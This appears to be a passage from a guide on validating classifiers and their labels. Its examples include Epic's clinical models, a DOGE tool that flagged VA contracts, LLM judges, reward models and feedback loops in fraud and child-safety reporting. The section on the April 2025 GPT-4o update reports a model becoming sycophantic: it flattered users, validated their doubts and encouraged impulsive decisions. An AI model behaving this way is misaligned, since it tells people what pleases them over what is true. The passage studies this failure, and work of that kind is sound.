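*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, which covered more than 2.3 million patients. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUC from three studies was 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

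Other tools also did worse than advertised, but poor labels may not always be the reason. Epic's End-of-Life Care Index predicts death, which is about as clear a label as medicine has, yet its AUC fell from 0.89 in Epic's own tests to 0.76 in the pooled studies. It was 0.82 in the study of adults aged 65 or older, but 0.73 and 0.71 in the two studies of cancer patients, probably because patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank by risk. Epic's Deterioration Index had an AUC of 0.79, close to the company's own 0.80. A drop in performance at a new site shows that something has changed, but the tester still has to find out whether it was the labels, the patients or both.

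Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model had since been validated separately (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is true, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Building a reference standard

A benefits office that wants a fair test should start with its own recent claims, because a vendor's results from a different city, or from before the last change in benefit rules, are a poor substitute. The first sepsis model, for example, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even with the second version, which each hospital trains locally, the score needed to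 catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites.

Each file given to the classifier should contain only what it contained on the day the office would have had to decide. The investigators who supply the correct answers should also be able to interview the claimant, check with employers and see what happened afterwards, because a reference standard is useful only if it rests on better evidence than the classifier has.

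At least two investigators should judge each claim against the written standard, without seeing the original label, the classifier's score or each other's answers. It helps if they did not work on the training labels, since those who did may repeat the same habits. They should be able to answer "cannot tell", and the office should keep every answer so that it can report results by level of agreement. If competent investigators with all this evidence split three to two on whether a claimant acted knowingly, the claim falls short of 95% certainty, whatever score the classifier gives it.

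Some claims also have an outcome that doesn't depend on the investigators' opinion, such as a tribunal's ruling or a payroll record that shows when a job began. The office should use these outcomes where it can, but carefully. Only some claimants appeal, and those who do may be better advised or more certain of their case. The office's decision can also affect the outcome. Someone whose payments have stopped may give up and break off contact, which is easy to mistake for an admission of guilt.

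The sample needs enough hard cases. Suppose 90% of claims have simple files, on which the classifier is right 99% of the time, and 10% have complicated files, on which it is right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%, which hides the lower accuracy on complicated files. A random sample of 200 claims would include only about 20 complicated ones, too few to estimate its accuracy on them well. The office could instead draw 100 of each kind and report the two results separately. The plain average over this sample would be 89.5%, so to estimate overall accuracy the office must weight each result by that kind's share of all claims.

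To show directly that the false positive rate is below 0.048%, the office would need about 6,240 honest claims, all thoroughly investigated and none of them flagged. It would need only 59 randomly chosen flagged claims, the same number as in the audit of labels, to show with 95% confidence that precision is above 95%, provided all 59 prove fraudulent.

That test often fails good classifiers, though. One with a true precision of 98% would fail about 70% of the time, because at least one of the 59 claimants would be honest. With 181 flagged claims, the office can accept up to four mistakes at the same level of confidence, and the same classifier would pass about 70% of the time. The office has to set the sample size and the number of permitted mistakes beforehand. If it keeps adding claims until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

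Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before anyone acts on its scores, as Dutta and colleagues did. The benefits office can do the same for a few months, which gives it current claims to investigate and keeps the scores from influencing the investigators. It should also keep the finished reference standard away from whoever develops the classifier. A developer who can test the classifier against it repeatedly will keep whichever changes improve its results, including those that help only by chance, and the office will then need a fresh set of claims for an unbiased test.

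## Using a general-purpose language model as the classifier

A benefits office with no labelled claims, or none it trusts, can still have a classifier running within a day. It gives each claim to a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with written instructions (a prompt) to answer "fraud" or "no fraud". Nobody trains the model for this task, so there are no training labels to audit.

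The answers still depend on what the model learned earlier. Its developers first trained it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and from this it learned how people generally use a word like "fraud". They then trained it on sample replies and on people's ratings of which replies were better. Developers seldom disclose the text or the ratings in any detail, so the office can inspect only its own instructions.

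None of this replaces labels made for the decision. The model learned about fraud from lawyers, journalists and novelists, few of whom had this office's rules in mind. The raters judged whether replies were helpful, not whether a claimant had lied. The instructions can include the office's definition of fraud. If they don't, the model will still answer, using some general sense of the word. To find out how well this works, the office has to compare the model's answers with a reference standard built by experts.

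### Whether the model applies the written definition

Even an ordinary word like "protest" can need a definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions used by four projects that collect data on protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and any event at which the protesters are violent. Another sets no minimum and includes violent and online protests. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest in one dataset but not in another.

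Human annotators who were told only to look for "protests" would soon ask whether strikes count, and the researcher would have to decide. A language model labels every article even if the definition leaves that question open, and the labels look plausible. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure". In their simulations, switching to a more accurate model did not remove the bias that an incomplete definition causes.

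Supplying a definition doesn't guarantee that the model will use it either. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping definitions between categories, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march". A model that followed the instructions would then label a rally "march". On news reports of American protests, Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the swapped definitions for 11% of the texts and the original ones for 56%. On sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the other answers matched neither.

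Training the models further on human-labelled examples improved their accuracy, but it also increased their adherence to the original categories by 5 to 29 percentage points and rarely made them follow the swapped definitions more often. Adding similar labelled examples to the prompt also raised accuracy, considerably on two of the three tasks. On those two tasks, however, a simple program that copied the most common label among the same examples achieved 74% to 93% of the gain. A model can therefore score well by imitating old labels while making little use of the written rules.

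The experiment used small and medium-sized open models, and larger recent ones may follow definitions much better. A sensible office also wouldn't define a march as a rally. But legal definitions often differ from everyday ones, and an office could run a milder version of the test on the model it plans to use by changing one rule in the prompt, such as whether a lodger's rent counts as income. It could then check that the answers change on the claims with lodgers and stay the same on the others.

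### The contracts marked "munchable"

In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a classifier that consisted of little more than a prompt. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a tool to find contracts the VA could cancel, which it labelled "MUNCHABLE". He had no experience of health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day.

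The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, only a few pages. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable". Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to flag, among other things, diversity programmes and work that VA employees could do themselves. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the levels in the prompt ran from bedside nursing, which was safe, to services "multiple layers removed" from care. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

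Some of the tool's mistakes came from the model. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A newer model could read whole contracts and would probably misread fewer numbers, but Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA had already paid for. ProPublica also found that some wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts, and a better model would still have copied those. The correct values were already in a public spending database, so the tool didn't need a language model to find them.

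Other mistakes came from missing information. A contract doesn't show whether a hospital has staff to take over the work, yet the tool flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that the VA could do the work itself. Lavingia acknowledged that some of these jobs might be better left to contractors, and that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from recruiting anyone to do them. In one case the model entered "not found" in every field. With so little information it should have answered "cannot tell", but it labeled the contract munchable because it found no evidence of patient care. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

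The prompt also didn't define its main terms, such as a "core" medical service, a "necessary" consultant or a "reasonable" price. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several layers removed from clinical care. That description is accurate, and a more capable model following the same instructions might well have flagged the service too.

| Fault | Would a newer model fix it? | Remedy |
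|---|---|---|
| Wrong contract values | Partly, but not where the document is out of date | Take the values from the spending database |
| Only the first pages read | Yes, if the tool sends the whole contract | Send the whole contract |
| No facts about staffing, legal duties or usual prices | Only where the facts are public and the model can search for them | Supply the facts, or give the question to someone who has them |
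| "Core", "necessary" and "reasonable" undefined | No, it would only guess more fluently | Write definitions and test them on contracts that experts have labelled |

The prompt also contained clarifications added in response to earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that all of them concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. These corrections lower the threshold for flagging a contract, and nobody seems to have counted how many more contracts the model wrongly flagged as a result.

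Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were made and that he would never recommend acting on the tool's output directly. He said that he had passed the list to VA employees, that they had corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. The VA likewise described several reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. It had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of them were on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap doesn't show that the tool caused those cancellations. It is unclear how thorough the reviews were, but if the reviewers examined each contract properly, the tool only sorted contracts for review, which requires much less accuracy.

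Testing the tool before the first list went out would have taken little effort. VA contracting officers and clinicians could have judged a couple of hundred contracts without seeing the tool's answers, and they would have immediately recognised mistakes like the ceiling lifts and the internet service.

### Language models as judges of expert work

Developers also use language models to grade other models' output, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Such a judge is a classifier with the categories "good" and "bad", and its results are very uneven in expert fields.

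DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether three models could detect when a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out information the patient needed. The models' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, which is no better than picking 90% of them at random.

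When a model and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn a pregnant woman against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The model's output gave a different reason, that the answer didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Scoring the model only on whether its verdicts match would credit it with recognising an omission it missed.

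Better prompts helped less than they seemed to. With examples and more detailed instructions, one model's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The new prompt made the model call more answers incomplete without making it any better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones.

The smaller dataset in this study deserves more trust than the larger one because clinicians marked its omissions themselves. In the larger one, another language model produced the reference answers by applying the doctors' criteria. No judge scored above 0.56 on the smaller dataset. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, so current models may do better than these figures suggest.

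Other studies are more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though agreement varied a lot with the task, the grading instructions and the model. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, compared its judge with experts on 300 answers. The judge's average kappa with the experts' final scores was 0.83, compared with 0.856 between the experts.

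The type of task explains some of the difference. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking clinical documents. On complex reasoning, agreement was 0.47 to 0.71, about as low as agreement among doctors. Thirteen of the studies used no human experts. Li and colleagues also note that a judge from the same family as the model it grades is likely to share that model's knowledge gaps, so it can approve the model's mistakes. In 27 of the 49 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family.

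A judge can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and retail customers, and had a language model pass or fail each one. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a stored correct version, only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, people confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that was not eligible for cancellation. The judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model passed 6. When Im also gave the stronger model the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

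### Calibrating a judge on expert-labelled cases

In 2026 several groups described ways to fit a judge to experts' decisions before relying on it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe one in detail in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They all work at Forum AI, which builds such judges, so they are evaluating their own method. They interview senior experts about specific AI outputs and turn the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to a set of cases, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Developers adjust the judge until it matches these labels, without changing the standards, and then test it on held-back cases.

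They tried this on the sources that AI models cite when answering questions about the news. Two experts sorted about 150 sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The judge's F1 score against the final labels was 0.81, and its kappa with the experts was 0.79 for detecting bad sources. Two AI coding agents that had to devise their own grading rules, without the experts' standards or labels, scored 0.03 and 0.30.

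That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the experts' standards defined what counted as a bad source and the two agents had to guess. It is good evidence that a capable model can't infer an unstated definition, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written standards and how much from tuning on labelled cases. Even the calibrated judge did poorly at rating the sourcing of a whole answer, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37. Goldfarb and colleagues treat an F1 score above 0.70 as successful calibration. That threshold may be high enough for comparing news chatbots, but it is far too low for stopping someone's benefits.

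The held-back cases matter because developers can tune a prompt to a test set just as they can tune a model. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, revised its judge's prompt on 20 pairs of answers and set aside another 179 until the prompt was final. The study also warns that its annotators had seen an earlier judge's assessments, which inflates their agreement with any similar judge.

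Expert labels can also correct a total when the judge remains biased. Suppose the office wants to know how many claimants reported a change in their household. A model reads all million files and reports 24%. Officials check 500 files drawn at random and find a change in 21% of them, where the model reported 26%. The model therefore overstates the figure by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is

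24% − (26% − 21%) = 19%.

If the model is wrong on 7% of files, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 points if the office used only the 500 checked files. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which this correction changes the conclusion. A student tests a feature that makes a chatbot write more plainly, but the LLM judge gives higher scores to long answers, and plain ones are shorter. The judge's raw scores show no measurable effect, while the scores corrected with a random sample of human labels show that the feature helps.

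Without a correction, even an accurate model's labels can lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimated that this happens 31% of the time with the best models it tested, and more than half the time on several tasks where the labels had F1 scores above 0.93. A few labelling mistakes are enough to cause this if they fall mostly on one of the groups being compared.

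The correction improves the total but doesn't show which files the model got wrong, so a benefits office can't use it to justify a decision about any one claimant. It also helps little with rare conditions. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and the model is wrong on 2%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the checked files alone. And if the experts work from an incomplete definition, the corrected figure will be wrong too, as Halterman and Keith point out.

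### Training a smaller classifier on a model's labels

Running a large model on millions of files is expensive, so developers often have it label a few thousand examples and then train a small classifier on those. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how much quality this loses. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on human labels and on labels written by two versions of a larger model, Qwen2.5. They repeated each training run five times and recorded how many test cases got the same answer every time. These are the results for the larger version of Qwen2.5.

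| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model's labels | Same answer in all five runs, human labels | Same answer in all five runs, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Political stance in party manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 88.5% | 77.5% |

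The model's labels for film reviews were nearly as good as people's. On manifestos, accuracy fell by 12 points, and about 70% of the texts got a different answer in at least one of the five runs. With similar variation, whether the office flagged a claimant could depend on which training run it kept. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this, because each run can make a similar number of errors on different cases.

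A larger labelling model didn't reliably help. It was a great improvement on product categories, where the smaller Qwen model's labels gave only 66% accuracy. With the larger model, the share of stable answers rose from 47% to 77.5% on tweets but fell from 50% to 30.5% on manifestos. Adding more examples didn't close the gap with human labels either, and rare categories were affected most. Lu and Smith attribute the remaining gap to systematic error in the model's labels.

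Lu and Smith tried two fixes. The first, replacing the model's least certain labels with human ones, barely improved accuracy and made the answers on tweets less stable. The second was to ask the model several times, with different examples in the prompt, and use human labels wherever its answers changed. This brought accuracy on manifestos back to 81.6% and the share of stable answers to 81.5%, almost as good as with human labels throughout. It requires several runs per example and some human work, which offsets part of the saving. Both Qwen models were small even for their time, and Lu and Smith expect better models to reduce the problem.

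### Reward models

The human ratings that shape a language model pass through a classifier of their own. A reward model is a model that scores replies, and developers train it on preference data: pairs of replies to the same request, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. It gives each reply a number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

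If replies A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that people would prefer A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Training raises the score of the preferred reply relative to the other until these probabilities fit the labels. Only the difference between scores matters, so no particular score means that a reply is good enough. If both replies in a pair are wrong, the label still marks one as preferred, and training still raises its score relative to the other.

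The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This can greatly amplify a small flaw in the labels. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two equally good replies 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering reply about 0.2 higher. Training favours the higher-scoring reply however small the difference, so unless something counteracts it, the raters' slight preference can become a habit of the language model.

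### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described a failure of this kind in its own product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records how a user felt on reading a reply but doesn't measure whether the advice turned out well. Users also sometimes prefer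 a reply that agrees with them, so their approval was an unreliable proxy label for quality when the honest answer was unwelcome. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that quotes the company's first statement, adds that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The explanation of why testing failed is better supported. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. The users liked the update, but this test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on it.

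Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their judgment was the closest thing to an independent reference, but OpenAI overruled them because the user results were positive. It later called that decision wrong, and has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

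### The quality of preference data

Research on preference data has mostly looked for labels that are wrong by the raters' own standard. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, a public human-labelled dataset, are wrong. It also argues that such mistakes cluster on complex or ambiguous requests, where a reward model can learn them as a pattern. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to look for pairs in which the preferred reply was apparently worse. It found preferences easier to confirm for code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see.

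In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame poor data for the weakness of publicly available reward models. They compared 31 of these models and found that as scores on the most popular benchmark rose from about 80 to above 90, results on seven newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Their remedy was to have people carefully label a relatively small set of pairs, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by the most similar human-labelled examples, and the process concentrated on the kinds of pairs the current reward model got wrong. The developers kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. One resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open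 model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. These are the developers' own results, but a gain of that size in a much smaller model is hard to explain without better data. In the last and largest stage, no person checked the labels. Models kept or relabelled pairs depending on whether their outputs matched the existing labels, so any mistake the models shared with the original labels would have survived.

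An error rate of 3.58% also doesn't measure whether raters prefer the right things. A ChatGPT user who gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up in April 2025 because he liked it had labelled it correctly, so a search for noisy labels would not have removed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists related problems that more careful rating can't settle, such as users disagreeing over whether a detailed answer is too long. A developer who wants a reward model for medical advice could have doctors judge a random sample of the pairs for safety and accuracy, without seeing which reply the raters chose, and count how often the raters had preferred the worse advice.

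## Following outputs into processes where nobody reviews them

A reward model's scores go into a training procedure without anyone reviewing them. Many ordinary classifiers now work the same way. The benefits office might write its classifier's answers into a database, and a payment program might read them overnight and stop payments based on them. The downstream process is whatever uses the output next, whether an office, a program or another model. If it acts on outputs that nobody has checked, a mismatch between the labels and the decision can persist for years.

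### How a fault disappears from view

Suppose the office keeps the 0.2 threshold it chose for its review queue. One claim scores 0.21, another scores 0.99, and both enter the database as a 1. An investigator who saw the scores would treat the claims very differently, but the payment program has only the 1s and stops both payments.

The database also has no field for how the training labels were made. The engineer who writes the payment program finds a column called "fraud" and reasonably assumes it records actual fraud. She can't tell that the labels recorded officials' suspicions, or that silence counted as guilt under the manual. The people who knew this may work in another department or have left.

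Complaints reveal only part of the problem. Of the 18,900 claimants the classifier flags, 9,900 are honest. If one in twenty of those honest claimants appeals and wins, the office sees 495 successful appeals, or 2.6% of everyone flagged. A manager who measures error by appeals will believe the system is right about 97% of the time, when its precision is 48%. The 1,000 people whose frauds the classifier missed have no reason to complain.

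Which errors get corrected therefore depends on who can complain. For example, the known corrections to the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract tool all dealt with contracts it had failed to flag.

### Looking only where the classifier points

An office that investigates only flagged claims learns nothing about the others, and it uses what it has learned to decide where to look next. Police forces that use software to predict where crime will happen have the same problem, and researchers have studied it most closely in policing.

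Suppose that in each of two regions, north and south, 10% of suspicious claims are fraudulent. The office can open 100 files a month. In the first month it happens to open 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and finds fraud at the same rate in both. From then on it sends its investigators wherever the records show the most fraud.

| Month | Files opened, north | Files opened, south | Frauds found, north | Frauds found, south | North's share of all recorded fraud |
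|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 87% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

By the fourth month, the north appears from the records to have nine times as much fraud as the south. Every monthly report looks normal because investigators keep finding fraud in one file out of ten. Dividing the files in proportion to recorded fraud instead would keep the split at 60 to 40 on average. This would stop the split from growing more uneven, but it would never correct the accidental imbalance from the first month.

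Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, police choose between two neighbourhoods with probabilities that depend on the crime recorded in each, and they record new crime only where they go. If one neighbourhood has slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The model is much simpler than a real police force, where commanders know things that aren't in the software, so it shows how the loop works but doesn't measure its strength in any particular city.

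In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published policing algorithm on real records of drug offences in Oakland, California, and compared its output with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many offences, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, and surveys of drug use contain errors, but those errors would have to be very large to explain the difference.

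The benefits office can correct its fraud figures if it knows how likely it was to open each file. Suppose each region has 500 suspicious claims. In the first month the office opened 12% of them in the north, so each fraud it found there represents 1/0.12, or about 8.3, and the six it found represent 50. It opened 8% in the south, so each fraud there represents 12.5, and the four it found also represent 50. Ensign and colleagues propose applying the same principle by discarding some of the incidents from heavily patrolled places. The office has to keep opening at least a few southern files, because no correction works without any findings to weight.

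### Outputs that return as labels

The feedback loop is stronger when nobody investigates and the system's own answers become the records. Suppose the payment program closes every stopped claim with the code "fraud", and staff remove the code only for the 495 claimants who win appeals. Then 18,405 claims are labelled "fraud", although 9,405 of them are honest, and the 1,000 frauds the system missed are labelled "honest".

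Two years later a developer trains a new classifier on these records. If it reproduces them perfectly, it will score 100% on the held-back claims, and the office will probably consider it a success, even though 51% of the people it flags will be honest.

Missed cases can build up in the same way. Suppose each new classifier catches 90% of the frauds its predecessor recorded, and none that its predecessor missed. The first catches 9,000 of the 10,000 real frauds, the next 8,100 and the third 7,290. All three have a measured detection rate of 90%, but the third catches only 73% of the real frauds. This is a pessimistic case, because a new classifier might catch frauds that earlier ones missed at random, though it probably won't catch a type that they consistently missed.

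When a model writes its predictions to a log or a shared table, another team may start using them without telling anyone. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called such users "undeclared consumers" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A change that improves the model for its intended purpose may then damage a system that its developers have never heard of.

Suppose a housing office can read the benefits database and begins refusing emergency housing to anyone with a 1 in the "fraud" column. The benefits office chose a low threshold because a false flag would waste a few hours of an investigator's time. Now a false flag can leave any of 9,900 honest people without a place to live, and no one decided that this was acceptable. If the benefits office lowers the threshold further to give its investigators a full week of work, the housing office will refuse more people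 without knowing why.

A feedback loop forms when the benefits office's developers add "refused emergency housing" to the facts their next classifier can use. This fact will predict past fraud flags extremely well, because it is a copy of them. Sculley and colleagues warn of such hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world, and recommend access controls that require new users of a system's output to register. Registration wouldn't stop the housing office from misusing the flag, but it would give someone the chance to object.

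### Reports of suspected child abuse

American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to locate the suspect or child and passes the report to the police, which in the United States often means a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly 11 million of them from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

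New Mexico took Meta to trial in early 2026 over child safety on its platforms, and investigators who receive these reports testified that Meta was sending them "junk" tips. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about risks to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026), and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The jury's finding doesn't settle whether the investigators were right about the tips.

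NCMEC told the Senate in a March 2026 letter that nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about online enticement and child sex trafficking had "consistency and quality issues", and that police could not pursue many of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the letter, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), also lists duplicate reports, violent content unrelated to children, and false positives from a classifier that looks for users who lie about their age. According to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. The newspaper doesn't make clear which reports these percentages are based on, and some of the closed reports may have been true.

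A prediction can be hard to act on when the people who receive it aren't told the reasons for it. In a letter to the committee's chairman, Meta (2026) described the age classifier, which predicts age from profile details, account activity and interactions with others. When the classifier suggested that an adult-looking account in an exploitation case belonged to a minor, Meta reported the case. But the reports did not adequately explain why Meta believed this, so police could not persuade judges to let them demand the account's records. Police also lacked the staff to visit every possible child.

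Meta then added explanations, the user's profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation, in case the user had mentioned an age. In December 2025 it introduced an annotation for cases in which the classifier's prediction was the only evidence that a minor was involved. Meta says the classifier had been in use for years by then. This one annotation restored much of the information police needed to decide how seriously to take a report.

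Some of the bad reports had causes other than a classifier's judgment, and retraining a classifier would not have prevented them. Meta traced the violent content to a fault in how its software bundled files, and a surge of near-duplicates to an expansion of scanning on Instagram. In September 2025 it agreed with NCMEC on a new category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC would pass on only as information. A coding error at NCMEC sent these reports directly to the task forces anyway, and Meta didn't notice for four months. Meta says fixing the error reduced the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%.

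A change in the law also contributed. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended mandatory reporting to online enticement and child sex trafficking. It also raised the maximum fines for platforms that knowingly fail to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call*. NCMEC's *The work never stops* records a rise in trafficking reports from platforms from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the new total a more realistic picture of the problem, so many of the additional reports were presumably worth having.

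The Act also gives platforms a reason to set a lower threshold for reporting. A platform that withholds a true report risks a fine, while a false report mostly burdens the police. A company that considers only the consequences for itself will therefore report cases that an investigator would call junk, even with an excellent classifier. The Act can't account for the bundling fault or the unexplained age predictions, though, and the public figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

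Meta's classifier training data are not public, so outsiders can't examine the labels. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) names several kinds of detection tool, including a new language-model detector for advertisements that covertly direct people to illegal material, but doesn't describe the examples used to train them. The case is therefore evidence of what happens when unexplained outputs reach people who can't check them, but not of whether poor training labels produced any of the false reports.

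Meta also reports that it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026, and found over 97% of them before any user reported them. The total leaves out content that neither Meta nor a user found, so the 97% is not a detection rate. It could be just as high if Meta's systems missed half of the child exploitation content on the platform. It also doesn't measure false positives.

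The faults became easier to fix once somebody asked the people who received the reports. After the Senate inquiry, NCMEC said all eight companies it had criticised had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's reports to NCMEC are a clearer example of missing review, because Amazon later checked them and published the result. The company scans images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. In 2025 it removed and reported 1,098,047 items of possible child sexual abuse material. Only afterward did Amazon have people review the items, and they confirmed 4,376 (Amazon, 2026). The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

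Amazon's system compared files with a list of known abuse images, and Amazon has published nothing showing that a trained classifier made the decisions, but the same arithmetic applies. If the "billions" of items Amazon says it scanned were two billion, the false positive rate was about 0.055%, close to the 0.048% that the benefits office needs for 95% precision. But Amazon's precision was only 0.4%, because real abuse images are so rare among ordinary pictures on the web.

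Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's explanation that it deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold". That makes sense for cleaning training data, because removing a million harmless pictures out of billions does almost no harm, while keeping one abuse image is a serious failure. If keeping one is 1,000 times as bad as losing a harmless picture, Amazon should remove anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being abuse. But Amazon also sent the list of flagged images to a clearinghouse that serves the police, and that threshold is far too low for police work.

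No one who received the reports could have found the mistake. NCMEC confirmed in Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash value, the short code used for matching. They also gave no location or suspect, so the police couldn't act on any of them. That limited the harm to innocent people, but it also meant that no investigation would reveal that the picture was harmless.

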